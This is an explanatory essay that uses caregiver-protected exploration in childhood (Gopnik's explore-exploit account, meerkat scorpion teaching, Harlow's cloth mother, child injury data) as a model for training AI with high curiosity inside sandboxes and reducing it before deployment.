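# Caregiver-protected exploration in childhood as a model for training AI in sandboxes

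## What is the proposal, and what do its terms mean?

Young mammals and birds spend the first part of their lives playing and experimenting a great deal while adults feed them, guard them and deal with the consequences of their mistakes. The proposal is to train artificial intelligence in a similar way, by letting a system explore freely in a closed environment where mistakes do little harm, then making it less exploratory before deploying it in the real world. It is aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn most of the intellectual tasks that people can do.

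A toddler sits on a kitchen floor with a saucepan, a spoon and a bunch of keys. She bangs, drops and chews them. Her father has already moved the knives out of reach, he takes the keys away when she heads for the electric socket, and he will make lunch whether or not she learns anything.

The child's counterpart in AI is an agent, a program that chooses actions and learns from the results. *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023) describes a simulated room that contains an "infant" agent, a "caregiver" agent and two movable balls. The infant agent tries actions and learns from a curiosity-like reward. It can do no harm, because the room is only simulated.

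Both are cases of protected exploration, in which someone other than the explorer lightens or bears the burden of exploring. A caregiver is any adult or older helper, parent or not, who feeds, guards or teaches the young. The toddler's father does all of that, whereas the simulation itself keeps the infant agent safe. The simulated caregiver follows a fixed routine and provides no protection, but it gives the infant agent something to learn about. The more closely the caregiver's behaviour depended on the infant agent's, the better the infant agent learned to predict difficult scenes.

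### Exploration, exploitation and reward

Exploring means trying options with uncertain results in order to learn, while exploiting means using the option already known to work well. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, gives the example of choosing between a reliable old restaurant and a new one that may be better or worse. She also describes the formal version researchers study, the "bandit" problem, in which a player chooses between a lever that pays out half the time and one with an unknown payoff.

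The choice between the levers depends on how many pulls are left, as an invented example shows. Suppose the old lever gives ten points half the time, an average of five per pull. The new lever gives either nine points on every pull or nothing ever, with equal odds, and one pull reveals which. On the last pull of the game, the old lever is the better choice because the new one averages only 4.5 points. With ten pulls left, it is better to try the new lever first. That pull averages 4.5 points, and the player then uses whichever lever turned out better for the other nine, averaging 7 points per pull. The total averages 67.5 points, compared with 50 for a player who never tries the new lever.

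Reinforcement learning is training in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned it. Without some push to explore, the system would settle on an action it already knows is rewarded and stop trying others. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) lists several remedies. The simplest, ε-greedy exploration, makes the system take a random action some small fraction ε of the time and the best action it knows otherwise. More elaborate methods have the system set its own goals, or add extra rewards that steer it towards useful experience. As Gopnik notes, finding the best balance between exploring and using what is already known is computationally intractable in any realistically complex environment, so people and machines rely on rules of thumb.

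### Curiosity as a reward

A curiosity drive is a reward for novelty, surprise or information gained, whatever use the information has. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the usual formal treatment: the agent receives "extrinsic" reward from the task and "intrinsic" reward from exploring, and it seeks to maximize the sum. Designers commonly put a weight on the second term:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

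The agent has no curiosity drive when β is zero, but when β is large it seeks out things to learn even if the task gives no reward for doing so.

There is less agreement on what the curiosity term should measure. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) name novelty, surprise and information gain as the leading candidates for what guides people when no outside reward is near, and point out that these signals lead to different exploration strategies in artificial agents. A well-known problem with rewarding unpredictability alone is that the agent can become fixed on white noise, such as television static, which stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it.

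One fix is to reward learning progress. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a robot whose reward was proportional to the decrease in its prediction errors, so it chose whichever physical experiment most improved its predictions. A robot rewarded this way would get no reward from watching static, because its prediction errors would never fall, or from a toy it had fully mastered. This reward is also closer to human curiosity if, as *Causality in the human niche* suggests, people respond more to how fast their uncertainty shrinks than to the uncertainty itself.

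The word "curiosity" means rather different things when applied to people and to agents trained with intrinsic rewards. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (2022) argues that intrinsic rewards produce behaviour conceptually unlike curiosity. Someone curious about a riddle wants to learn the answer, not to hear the riddle again, and she is satisfied once she has it. The usual intrinsic rewards do not distinguish the situation that raises a question from the one that settles it. A finding about children's curiosity therefore does not automatically apply to an agent with a large β.

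Instrumental curiosity is seeking information because it helps reach some other goal, with no reward for the information itself. The essay *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that an AI pursuing difficult aims probably has to notice its surprises and investigate them, but need not value doing so for its own sake. This distinction matters for the proposal because setting β to zero removes the drive to seek information for its own sake, while instrumental curiosity can remain, and for most jobs it should.

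(Today's language models may start from the other end. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, asserts in its subtitle that large language models lack environmental curiosity. If so, designers who begin from a language model would have to add curiosity before they could take it away.)

A sandbox is an environment separated from the outside world and intended to keep the effects of a system's actions limited, recorded and reversible. Deployment is when a trained system begins to act in the world for its users. The proposal is to keep the formula's β high in the sandbox and lower it before deployment.

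### Gopnik's account of childhood

Gopnik begins with how long human children depend on others for food, and how much they need. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, while human children, even in foraging societies, cannot support themselves until they are at least fifteen. At rest, a four-year-old's brain uses more than 60 per cent of the child's calories, compared with around 20 per cent for an adult's. Human childhood also lengthened over the same fairly brief period of evolution in which human intelligence changed. Gopnik takes this timing, and the amount of food others must provide, as signs that the long childhood contributes to human intelligence.

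She next draws on computer science, where the many approaches to the explore–exploit problem generally have a learner begin by exploring and move gradually to exploiting. Beginners know least, so they have the most to gain from new information. And when time is limited, a learner who finds information early has more chances to use it, as in the lever game.

Gopnik applies the same reasoning to the search for ideas, where the computational parallel is simulated annealing. A program that searches a huge space of possible solutions by making only small changes and keeping the improvements will get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve, even if a much better one exists elsewhere. Her column *Exploration vs. Exploitation* gives the example of early computer interfaces. Anyone who made only small variations on the typewriter keyboard would have kept typing commands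 forever, because the mouse was too different a design to reach that way.

Simulated annealing deals with this problem by using a number called the temperature, T. The program always accepts an improvement. In the standard version, it also accepts a change that makes things worse by an amount Δ, with probability e^(−Δ/T). When T is 5, it accepts a setback of size 1 about 82 per cent of the time, so it wanders widely across the landscape. When T has fallen to 0.2, it accepts the same setback about once in 150 tries, so in practice it only climbs. The name comes from metallurgy, where heating a metal and then cooling it makes it more robust.

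Childhood, on this account, is the hot phase. Distractibility, impulsiveness and variable behaviour widen search but interfere with planned action, so an animal that had to feed itself would struggle if it had many of these traits. A long protected childhood puts search and planned action into different periods of one life. Honeybees instead divide the work between individuals, with scouts and workers. Gopnik sees three advantages in dividing it by age. The child who learns and the adult who benefits are the same person, which removes the free-rider problem. The carers are mostly relatives, who have a genetic stake in the outcome. And childhood comes before adulthood without anyone having to arrange it.

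The annealing comparison leaves out the danger of acting, which matters for any use of it in AI safety. A program that accepts a terrible solution at high temperature does no harm, since the solution is only a set of numbers in memory, but a child who tries a terrible action has actually done it. Gopnik distinguishes internal exploration, the search through hypotheses, from external exploration, the search for new data by acting. Annealing models the internal kind, while caregivers and sandboxes are useful mainly for the external kind, where the danger is.

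Her evidence divides along the same line. In one set of experiments, participants worked out which blocks made a machine light up. Children and adults did equally well when a single block was enough. When the machine needed a combination of blocks, which both groups had thought unlikely, the children were substantially better at working that out. This was internal exploration, which carried little risk for either group. In a later experiment, participants chose which blocks to try, and a rule combining two features, such as colour and pattern, determined whether a block brought a reward or a penalty. Adults who met one bad block tended to avoid everything that shared its most obvious feature, so they never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks, took the penalties, and learned the rule. The second result is the one that bears on the proposal,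 though the penalties were those of a laboratory game.

Fitted models provide some supporting evidence. Reinforcement learning models have their own temperature, which sets how often a learner departs from the option it rates highest. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a finding by Nussenbaum and Hartley that models with a higher temperature best describe children's choices. This support is limited because a high fitted temperature alone doesn't show whether a child is exploring or has lost interest.

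Gopnik sets out several rivals to her account. Long childhoods might be a by-product of selection for long lives or large brains. They might give the young time to absorb the skills of adult hunters and foragers. Or social intelligence might be the link, since infants with many carers have to manage them all. Across birds, mammals and insects, longer immaturity and more parental investment go with larger relative brain size and more reliance on learning. Gopnik calls this correlation general "though not perfect", and it would fit several of these explanations.

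The cooling also does not always run in one direction. In her laboratory's work, adolescents were as flexible as preschoolers in considering unlikely social explanations, and more flexible than school-age children. Her column adds that some of the most effective computing techniques alternate repeatedly between exploration and exploitation. So reducing an AI's curiosity once, at deployment, is one of several schedules that the parallel with childhood would allow.

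### The argument in six premises

The proposal is an argument from analogy, and it goes like this:

1. A general learner must explore, and exploration is risky.
2. Caregivers make exploration cheap for the young.
3. That protection is what makes high curiosity affordable.
4. A sandbox can do for a machine what a caregiver does for a child.
5. Designers can lower a system's curiosity at deployment.
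6. What the system learned inside the sandbox holds outside it.

Therefore, developers of AGI should let curiosity run high only inside monitored environments with limited consequences, and reduce it before deployment.

No single author has published this proposal as a plan. It combines ideas from several people who wrote for different purposes and might well reject the whole. Gopnik supplies most of the first three premises as a theory of human evolution. She comes closest to engineering in a short statement, *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*. The statement recalls Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that builders of AI might do better to simulate a child's mind than an adult's, and presents childhood as evolution's solution to a tension that also arises in AI.

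The lever game shows how the first three premises fit together. Suppose that the new lever, if it is bad, also jams the whole machine permanently. The jammed machine is a trap, meaning a state the learner cannot leave, like death, destruction or permanent damage. With ten pulls left, trying the new lever now earns 45 points on average, because it has an equal chance of earning 90 or nothing, while staying with the old lever earns 50. More pulls would not help, because the new lever would still average 4.5 points a pull and the old one 5.

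If a mechanic stands by to clear any jam at once and pay for the repair, the gamble is worth 67.5 points again and the player should take it, even though nothing about the player has changed. With a big enough prize behind the new lever, the gamble would be worth taking even without a mechanic. The game therefore shows how premise 3 could be true, but observation is needed to determine whether it is true of animals. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) did find, in simple simulated boards of squares called grid worlds, that fatal danger changes how well different exploration strategies work.

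Premise 4 applies the analogy to machines. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) make the comparison at the end of *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a mathematical paper on why unrestricted exploration is dangerous. They observe that parents try to keep a child's surroundings "nearly ergodic". An ergodic environment has no traps, so the learner can reach every state from every other. They explain that "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not", and suggest that the field may need more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents. A parent, however, watches one child and steps in as things happen, while the builders of a sandbox have to decide much of what it will permit before the system starts.

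On premise 5, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AGI designs that resemble the brain, thinks such a system needs a curiosity drive early in training but could probably do without it later. Cloos and colleagues have tested a switch from high to low curiosity in an experiment. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* surveys earlier work on staged training, in which researchers gradually widened what an agent could observe or made its tasks harder, and finds that none of it dealt with how the agent's motivation should change during training.

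Even if premises 2 and 3 were false, there would still be an engineering case for sandboxes, because premises 1, 4, 5 and 6 hardly mention children (premise 4 would need rewording to say that a sandbox makes exploration low-risk). Childhood adds a kind of existence proof, since at least one general learner may have arisen through protected exploration. This example is useful only if the protection was really responsible for the result.

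The analogy looks weakest at premise 6. A toddler explores a kitchen with the same gravity as the kitchens she will cook in as an adult, and the same knives, though they are kept out of her reach. Reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally worked with grid worlds and two-dimensional games, while children act in a rich three-dimensional world, as AIhub's *Exploring exploration* (2020) points out. The differences between a training environment and the world it represents are called the simulation gap. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) calls for simulators that are both realistic and optimized for speed, and lists this among the unsolved technical challenges. Premises 4 and 6 are also in tension. Builders can make a sandbox safer by isolating it more completely from the world, but this is likely to widen the simulation gap.

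## How do caregivers make exploration cheap, and how cheap is it?

The argument's second premise is that caregivers let the young explore with little loss or danger. *The elaboration of exploratory play* (Pelz and Kidd, 2020) identifies two drawbacks of exploring. A monkey that searches unfamiliar foliage for fruit gives up time it could have spent at trees it already knows, and it risks meeting dangerous animals. Caregivers make the lost time matter less by feeding the young. They reduce the danger by keeping watch, choosing or altering the places where the young spend their time, introducing hazards gradually, and stepping in after a mistake.

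### Feeding

A well-fed child can spend an afternoon on something useless, and human adults provide food for an unusually long time. By Gopnik's figures, human foragers become self-supporting at least eight years later than chimpanzees, and other people have to supply part of a child's food throughout that time. The child's brain also uses a lot of energy, which increases the amount of food she needs.

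Human births also come closer together than those of our nearest primate relatives, so dependent children accumulate. If a family had a child every four years, every child survived, and each needed feeding until fifteen, the adults would usually have four to feed at once. If each child could feed itself at seven, as a chimpanzee can, they would never have more than two.

Gopnik says children can spend their childhood exploring because they get care from fathers who stay with the mother, from relatives and unrelated helpers, and from grandmothers past childbearing age. Each kind of help occurs in a few other species, but the other great apes have none of them, and no other species seems to have them all. A chick, by contrast, hatches with elaborate but narrow abilities, uses them competently from the start and matures quickly, so it needs much less support from adults.

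Meerkats, a kind of mongoose from the dry parts of southern Africa, are closer to the human arrangement. They live in groups of three to forty, and a dominant pair produces most of the pups. The pups cannot find their own prey at first, so they follow the foraging adults and beg. In *Dominant female meerkats do not use aggression to elevate work rates*, experimenters played recorded begging calls through a loudspeaker near the dominant female, and adults repeatedly carried food to it. When the experimenters paused the sound, the adults gave 61 per cent of these items to the nearest pup and ate the rest. A pup that catches nothing can still get a meal by begging.

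For many young animals, hunger is a bigger threat than anything they might explore. Mattlin (1978) followed New Zealand fur seal pups on islands off the country's west coast over two breeding seasons. About 20 per cent died within fifty days of birth, and starvation caused 70 per cent of those deaths. So about fourteen of every hundred pups starved, and about six were lost to stillbirth, suffocation, drowning, trampling or predators. A caregiver who only provided food reliably would have prevented most of these deaths.

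### Guards and safer places

While a meerkat group forages, one or more adults stay behind with the pups that are too young to travel. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, one or two non-breeding animals can do up to 80 per cent of all the babysitting in a group. Babysitters don't hunt while on duty, so much of the pups' safety depends on those one or two animals missing meals.

Pied babblers, birds that also live in groups in southern Africa, guard their young with a call. Adults purr as they feed the nestlings, which come to associate the sound with food. Once the young have left the nest, adults purr to lead them away from danger or towards food. Adults that purr a lot during the training put on less weight. Guarding can depend on the young as much as on the adults, because the call is useless until the young have learned to come to it.

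Adults can do less of this watching if they limit where children may go. The anthropologist David Lancy's *Playing With Knives* (2016) draws on accounts of childhood from several hundred societies. Tsimané men in Bolivia are reluctant to take small children hunting because the forest is dangerous and because children make noise and frighten the game. In some foraging bands that travel long distances over rough ground, the children stay behind and play, or gather food themselves, within a few miles of camp. Because these limits keep children away from the worst hazards, adults can supervise them much less closely around the remaining ones.

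Adults in many societies restrict infants far more tightly, by swaddling them, strapping them to cradleboards or keeping them in baskets. A historian whom Lancy quotes compares the swaddled baby to a turtle in its shell, safe enough to leave with a slightly older child. This protection takes little effort, but it works by preventing nearly all exploration except looking around. Lancy also warns against reading too much concern for learning into such customs. Adults seldom arrange things mainly to help children learn, and a cradleboard keeps a baby in place while its mother is busy.

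### Danger in doses

Keeping the young away from a hazard doesn't help if they will eventually have to deal with it. Scorpions are nutritious food for meerkats, but *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* notes that a meerkat that handles a scorpion badly can die from its sting. Pups have to practise on scorpions to become competent, but practising on an intact one could kill them.

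Thornton and McAuliffe (2006), in *Teaching in Wild Meerkats*, showed how older group members help pups through this stage. The newspaper Mail & Guardian reports that the researchers watched 13 groups in South Africa's Kuruman River Reserve and that the work took more than 2,000 hours over 22 months. The researchers call the older animals helpers, whether or not they are the parents. Helpers can give a pup a scorpion that is dead, alive but without its sting, or intact. They give the youngest pups mainly dead or disabled scorpions, and give intact ones more often as the pups grow. Sohn reports in *Feeding School for Meerkats* that, across all kinds of prey, younger pups received it alive 65 per cent of the time and older pups 90 per cent.

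The helper usually stays to watch. If the pup hangs back, the helper may nudge the prey towards it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Wild meerkats school their young*. So helpers shield pups and also press reluctant ones to take on prey they would rather avoid.

The researchers wanted to know how helpers judge what a pup is ready for. Pups' begging calls change with age, and helpers often catch and disable prey out of sight of the pup they will give it to. The researchers therefore played recordings of older pups to groups with young pups. The helpers began bringing live prey, which these pups were too young to handle. When the researchers played the calls of young pups to groups with older ones, the helpers brought dead prey. Helpers evidently use the sound of begging as a simple proxy for a pup's skill. This works well as long as calls and skill develop together, but it fails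 when the calls are recordings of pups of a different age.

The final experiment tested whether practice with live prey makes a difference. For three days the researchers took the helpers' place and gave some pups four live scorpions a day, with the stings removed. They gave the pups' siblings either dead scorpions or the same weight of hard-boiled egg. Comparing siblings of the same age and matching the weight of their food made it less likely that growth or nutrition explained the result. Afterwards, according to Sohn, all the pups that had practised on live scorpions could catch and kill one by themselves, but only a third of the egg-fed pups could. The practised pups were also faster and more dexterous than siblings given dead scorpions.

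This is good evidence that practice on a weakened hazard builds skill. It is weaker evidence for the grading itself, because no group of pups got intact scorpions from the first day. We therefore have to use the danger of scorpions to infer how many stings and deaths grading prevents.

Helpers give pups the more venomous of two kinds of scorpion intact more often than the less venomous kind. The less venomous kind is more aggressive and has large pincers, which often give inexperienced meerkats a painful pinch. Helpers remove the stings of both kinds about equally often, but they are more likely to kill the less venomous kind outright. One possible explanation is that helpers judge danger by the injuries they see most often, so frequent pinches would influence them more than rare deaths from venom.

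Human adults also match danger to a child's ability, though usually in simpler ways. A toddler among the Chewong of Malaysia may get an old, blunt knife to play with. Every household that Lancy knew among the Kpelle of Liberia had two to four mortars and pestles in graduated sizes, so that workers of different ages could all pound grain. Mayan girls learned to weave on a toy loom before they joined an expert at a real one. These tools all work, so the skills carry over when the child moves on to adult ones.

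### Rescue and repair

Helpers also step in when a scorpion gets away from a pup. About a quarter of the time, a helper catches it and brings it back, sometimes disabling it further first so that the pup's next attempt is easier. In the other cases, the pup loses a meal and a chance to practise. This would be serious if the pup had to live on what it caught, but another adult will soon feed it, which makes up for much of the loss.

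A rescuer must be near enough to notice a mistake and quick enough to act, and the mistake must be reversible. Some macaque mothers appear to encourage their infants to walk by moving away and then calling them back. The infant can try walking on its own with its mother close by. But another member of the group may seize it while she is out of contact, and infants taken this way have died of thirst or hunger.

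Caregivers differ in which mishaps they think need repairing. Among the Pirahã of the Amazon, the linguist Daniel Everett saw a small child swinging a nine-inch kitchen knife close to its own eyes and chest. When the child dropped the knife, its mother reached behind her, picked up the knife and gave it back without breaking off her conversation. In Zinacantán, a Mayan community in Mexico, adults who saw a three-year-old run barefoot through a fire offered no sympathy and remarked on his failure to pay attention. They were content to let him learn from the mishap.

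### The child's own weakness

Caregivers are only part of the reason exploration does children little harm. A small child is also weak and slow, so most of her mistakes can't do much damage. She falls over many times a day while she learns to walk, for example, but each fall releases little energy. The energy released when a body topples is roughly its weight multiplied by the height of its centre of mass. A 12-kilogram toddler with her centre of mass 45 centimetres up releases about 53 joules, while a 75-kilogram adult with a centre of mass at one metre releases about 735. Even per kilogram, the adult releases a little over twice as much.

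The child's effect on other people is even smaller. She can throw a spoon at her brother but not a chair, and her father can cross the kitchen before she reaches the stove. Her slowness also makes a caregiver's other work easier, because a caregiver who can always catch up with her doesn't have to stand next to her.

Nobody depends on a young child's work, either. Lancy reports that children under five in many societies have great freedom because adults do not yet hold them accountable for doing useful jobs reliably. This changes once their mistakes would harm the household. Among Mongolian herders, when a child older than four volunteers for a job she has not mastered, adults tell her she can't do it and give it to someone else. In villages on the Tapajós river in Brazil, adults ask a child who volunteers to guarantee that she will do the job competently, and tease her if she fails. The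 children mostly respond by practising harder on their own time, when they are free to do the job badly.

A child's weakness does not limit the harm she can do when the outcome doesn't depend on her strength, as with a loaded gun or a house fire. A fire grows the same way whoever started it, and small children on Vanatinai, an island in the South Pacific, handle burning sticks as well as sharp knives. A child's small size also exposes her to more harm. If a 12-kilogram toddler and a 75-kilogram adult swallow the same number of tablets, the toddler takes about six times the dose for her weight.

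AI developers who copied everything caregivers do would still have less protection, because caregivers also benefit from toddlers being too weak to do much damage. A system that writes software quickly and has a network connection is like the child with the burning stick, so its developers would have to impose limits that a toddler has from birth.

### The harm that remains

The zoologist Robert Harcourt published one of the few counts of animals that died while playing. He watched South American sea lions hunting young South American fur seals and reported in 1991 that they had attacked 102 times and killed 26 seals. Of those 26, 22 were playing when the sea lions caught them.

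The figure doesn't by itself show how much playing raises the risk. If the pups had played for 85 per cent of their waking time, a sea lion striking at random would have produced the same result. Pups sleep, suckle and lie about for much of the day, so playing very probably did raise the danger, plausibly because a pup wrestling with another watches its opponent and not the water. But the place may matter as much as the play. Jones, Wood and colleagues (2020), who studied Antarctic fur seal pups on South Georgia, describe beaches and water as places where pups can play, swim and learn but face a higher risk of injury and death.

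Fur seal mothers also leave their pups ashore while they hunt at sea. The pups Harcourt studied therefore lived on food from their mothers, but often had no caregiver present to guard them. The food gave them the time and energy to play but did not protect them from the sea lions. An animal that receives only some kinds of care can explore a great deal and still be in serious danger.

Human children have more guards and still die in large numbers. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF estimated in their *World Report on Child Injury Prevention* (2008) that unintentional injuries killed about 830,000 people under eighteen each year. Road crashes killed the most, about 260,000, but many of those deaths had little to do with exploring. Drowning killed about 175,000, burns 96,000, falls 47,000 and poisoning 45,000. These are much closer to the dangers that lead caregivers to fence a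 pond or lock a cupboard. The WHO's 2024 report on drowning estimated about 300,000 deaths across all ages in 2021, nearly a quarter of them children under five.

The world had about 2.2 billion people under eighteen at the time of the 2008 report, so at 830,000 deaths a year, about one child in 150 would die of an accidental injury before growing up. Suppose a child tries ten new things a day (an invented number), or about 66,000 over eighteen years. If each carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing her, about 6 per cent of children would die by exploring. The real figure for all accidents is roughly a tenth of that, so the average risk of each new thing can't be much more than one in ten million.

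This is an average, and the risk is spread unevenly. Nearly all of the 66,000 experiments are things like banging saucepans, and almost all the danger lies in a few encounters with water, traffic, fire and medicine. A caregiver who deals with those few things can ignore most of the rest. The 2008 report estimated that if every country adopted precautions already known to work, they would save at least 1,000 of the more than 2,000 children then dying each day. More than 95 per cent of the deaths were in low-income and middle-income countries, so how dangerous exploration is for a child depends heavily on where she does it.

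Many adults choose to leave knives within children's reach. Lancy found parents tolerating or encouraging toddlers' play with sharp blades in nearly every kind of environment where anthropologists have worked. Infants among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, suck on sharp knives, and adults show no concern until they need the knife. A Dusun father in Borneo explained why to a visiting researcher by asking, "How can you learn to use a knife if you do not use it?" An Aka mother in central Africa disliked seeing children play with machetes but said she let them because a child who saw its own blood would decide to stop.

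The policy has had both good and bad results. A researcher among the Maniq, who forage in the forests of southern Thailand, never saw a child hurt by a knife and found that all the four-year-olds could skin and gut small animals. On Vanatinai, a four-year-old girl had cut off parts of several fingers. Lancy's examples come from visitors who were mostly studying something else, and he gives no injury rates, so we can't tell from them which outcome is more typical. Some of the parents may also be judging the risk against greater everyday dangers than most readers face. The Dusun, for example, believed that children would die of accidents whether or not they played with knives.

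The Aka mother treats a small cut as useful because it teaches the child something that a warning would not. By her reasoning, a caregiver who prevented every cut would also remove information, so protection can't be measured only by how few injuries it allows. Lancy contrasts her approach with that of modern American families, citing a nine-year-old who asked a visitor to butter his bread because his parents did not let him use even a butter knife. If she is right, Cohen, Catt and Hutter's rule about broken arms and broken necks applies to cuts as well, though a machete can easily cause a cut that never heals.

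### Who pays

Exploration is less of a burden on the young when they have caregivers than it would be if they lived alone, but adults take on part of the difference, and some of the young still die.

How much protection and practice adults give the young depends on how much food the adults can spare, regardless of what the young need at the time. A meerkat may eat hundreds of small prey items in a day, so a helper loses little when a pup lets a scorpion escape, and researchers have found no effect of this teaching on helpers' weight. A cheetah whose cub lets a gazelle go may not eat again for several days, and hungry cheetah mothers are less likely to release live prey for their cubs. Young meerkat helpers that are still growing hand over less live prey than older ones do, and low-ranking babblers purr less in dry spells.

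The lever game can also include what the caregiver gives up. When a mechanic cleared every jam for free, trying the new lever was worth 67.5 points on average, compared with 50 for leaving it alone. Suppose instead that the mechanic loses points with each repair. The new lever jams the machine half the time, so a loss of 35 points per repair would cancel the 17.5-point advantage. Exploring benefits the player and the mechanic taken together only if each repair takes less than that, but the player would want to explore even if it took more, because the mechanic bears the loss. The same test applies to families and to anyone who runs a sandbox, but it requires measuring what the adults give up, which studies of children's exploration seldom do.

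If repairs are free again but the mechanic sometimes fails, leaving some jams permanent, trying the new lever is still the better bet as long as he clears more than two jams in nine. The threshold can be this low because the player has only ten pulls to lose. A child who drowns loses the rest of her life, and no one can reverse that, so adults have to deal with deep water before she reaches it.

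## Do the young explore more because they are protected?

In the lever game, a mechanic who clears every jam makes the new lever worth trying. The argument's third premise is that caregivers do the same for real children and animals, which lets the young be more curious than they could be alone. Showing that the young explore more than adults, or that they explore more when a caregiver is near, would not prove this. Both could be true even if protection had no effect on curiosity, since the young differ from adults in many ways and a caregiver does more than protect.

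### Children and adults at the same game

In an experiment that supports Gopnik's explore-first account, preschoolers kept trying blocks that adults had learned to avoid. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, showed participants sixteen blocks one at a time and let them decide whether to put each on a machine. A good block earned one sticker, or for adults one star worth two cents, and a bad block lost two. Participants who skipped a block lost nothing but didn't find out whether it was good. The blocks had spots or stripes, in black or white, and only one of the four combinations was bad.

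In the version that compared the ages directly, 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults also guessed whether each of the first four blocks would be good. Children showed no sign of expecting better results than adults did, but they were more willing to try a block they expected to be bad. Four- and five-year-olds did so about 76 per cent of the time, six- and seven-year-olds about 29 per cent, and adults about 6 per cent, according to a statistical model of the choices. The youngest children finished with an average of 8.75 stickers out of a possible 16, and the adults with 11.16 stars out of 16, but the youngest were much more likely than the adults to work out which combination was bad.

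In another experiment, the researchers chose the blocks. They showed some four- and five-year-olds and some adults what all four combinations did. Others saw only three, about as many as adults had tried when they were free to choose. Of those who saw all four, 59 per cent of the children and 43 per cent of the adults gave the right rule, compared with 16 per cent of the children and 6 per cent of the adults who saw three. So the adults who chose freely had mostly missed the rule because they stopped trying new combinations.

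It is less clear that the children kept looking out of curiosity. Later in the same experiment, the researchers explained the rule, demonstrated it and let everyone choose again with four new blocks. There was little left to find out, but the children still put 57 per cent of the bad blocks on the machine, compared with 7 per cent for the adults. A bad block made the machine show a red sad face, and some four-year-olds may have thought seeing it was worth losing two stickers. Some of the apparent exploration in this task may just come from children disliking losses less than adults do.

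Preschoolers consider what an unknown option might offer before choosing it. In *What's in the Box?*, Lapidow and Bonawitz (2023) had four- and five-year-olds collect marbles for a toy maze by choosing repeatedly between an open box, with its marbles showing, and a closed box drawn from a set. The children's choices depended on whether they knew what the closed boxes might contain, how many marbles to expect on average, and whether opening one would help them choose later, which a simple liking for the unknown would not explain.

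Pelz and Kidd found that children explore more broadly as they get older. They let 105 children, from just under two years old to twelve, play freely for five minutes or more in a cartoon kitchen on a tablet, where the children could chop, fry or salt food and feed it to monsters. To measure how varied the play was, they compressed the record of each child's actions, much as a computer zips a file, because a repetitive record shrinks more than a varied one. The older children's play was more varied, and they made more discoveries per touch, although age accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in how complex the play was.

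The two studies are compatible, because the cartoon kitchen had no penalties and Pelz and Kidd tested no adults. As children get older, they may become less willing to give up rewards for information but better at finding it. If so, lowering β in an AI's reward formula copies only the first change.

We cannot tell from this whether protection matters. Liquin and Gopnik tested the children in museums and preschools, with a friendly adult running the game and sometimes a parent close enough to interfere, while the adults played online. Children nearly always have more protection than adults, both in experiments and in ordinary life, so comparing the two age groups cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of protection.

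### A mother made of cloth

A better test compares the same animal with and without its caregiver. Harlow (1958) did something close to this with infant rhesus monkeys in *The Nature of Love*. He raised eight of them away from their mothers, each with two artificial mothers, one made of wire mesh and the other a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. Half the monkeys got their milk from the wire mother and half from the cloth one.

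Harlow put four of these monkeys in a strange room, six feet in each direction, containing objects that baby monkeys like to handle. He ran two three-minute sessions a week for eight weeks, with the cloth mother present every other time. At first the infants rushed to the cloth mother and clung to it. After a few more sessions they used it as "a base of operations", going off to handle an object and coming back before they tried another. When it was missing, they often froze in a crouch or ran from object to object screaming, and their distress scores were about twice as high. They clutched a cloth diaper that was always in the room, but it did not calm them.

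The same monkeys behaved very differently in alternate sessions, so the cloth mother's presence very probably caused the difference. However, the sample was small, with four monkeys, and Harlow reports scores for their distress but describes their exploration mainly in words.

A bigger difficulty for the premise is that the cloth mother gave no protection. It could not have driven off a predator or caught a falling infant, and the room was equally safe without it. It changed only how safe the monkeys felt. Feeding did not explain the effect either. Monkeys that got their milk from the wire mother were as distressed with it in the room as with no mother, and they reacted to the cloth mother just as the others did.

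An infant also had to know the cloth mother to be comforted by it. Four control monkeys raised without an artificial mother were slightly more distressed when the cloth mother was present than when it was absent. They may also have lacked physical contact with other monkeys, since *Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) describes a control group of four that had none for about eight months.

The cloth mother could also reduce exploration. Harlow took the four experimental monkeys away from their artificial mothers at about five and a half months and tested them repeatedly over the next six months. When they found the cloth mother in the room again, they clung to it and mostly ignored the objects. When Harlow covered the cloth mother with a clear plastic box, the monkeys were frustrated at first, but they soon began to explore again and often carried objects back to the box. They were nearly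 as calm as when they could touch the cloth mother.

### Parents and strangers

Psychologists call a caregiver used in this way a secure base. Mary Ainsworth and Silvia Bell studied the effect in one-year-olds in *Attachment, Exploration, and Separation* (1970). Their procedure, the Strange Situation, takes place in an unfamiliar room with toys, where the mother and a stranger come and go in the same order for every infant. The infants explored less after their mothers left. Because of the fixed order, some of the drop could have come from tiredness or built-up distress. Harlow's alternating sessions deal with that problem better.

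Later researchers used the procedure to classify children by how they relate to their caregivers. *The fetus/infant* (Santaguida, Pagnoni and Bergamasco, 2026) describes securely attached children as trusting others and themselves. Children with an anxious attachment are so preoccupied with the caregiver that other behaviour, such as exploration, suffers. Those with an avoidant attachment suppress signs of need even when they need help, and they often explore a great deal. So exploring a lot does not necessarily mean that a child feels protected. Two children may pick up the same number of toys, one because she trusts her mother to help and the other because she has stopped expecting help.

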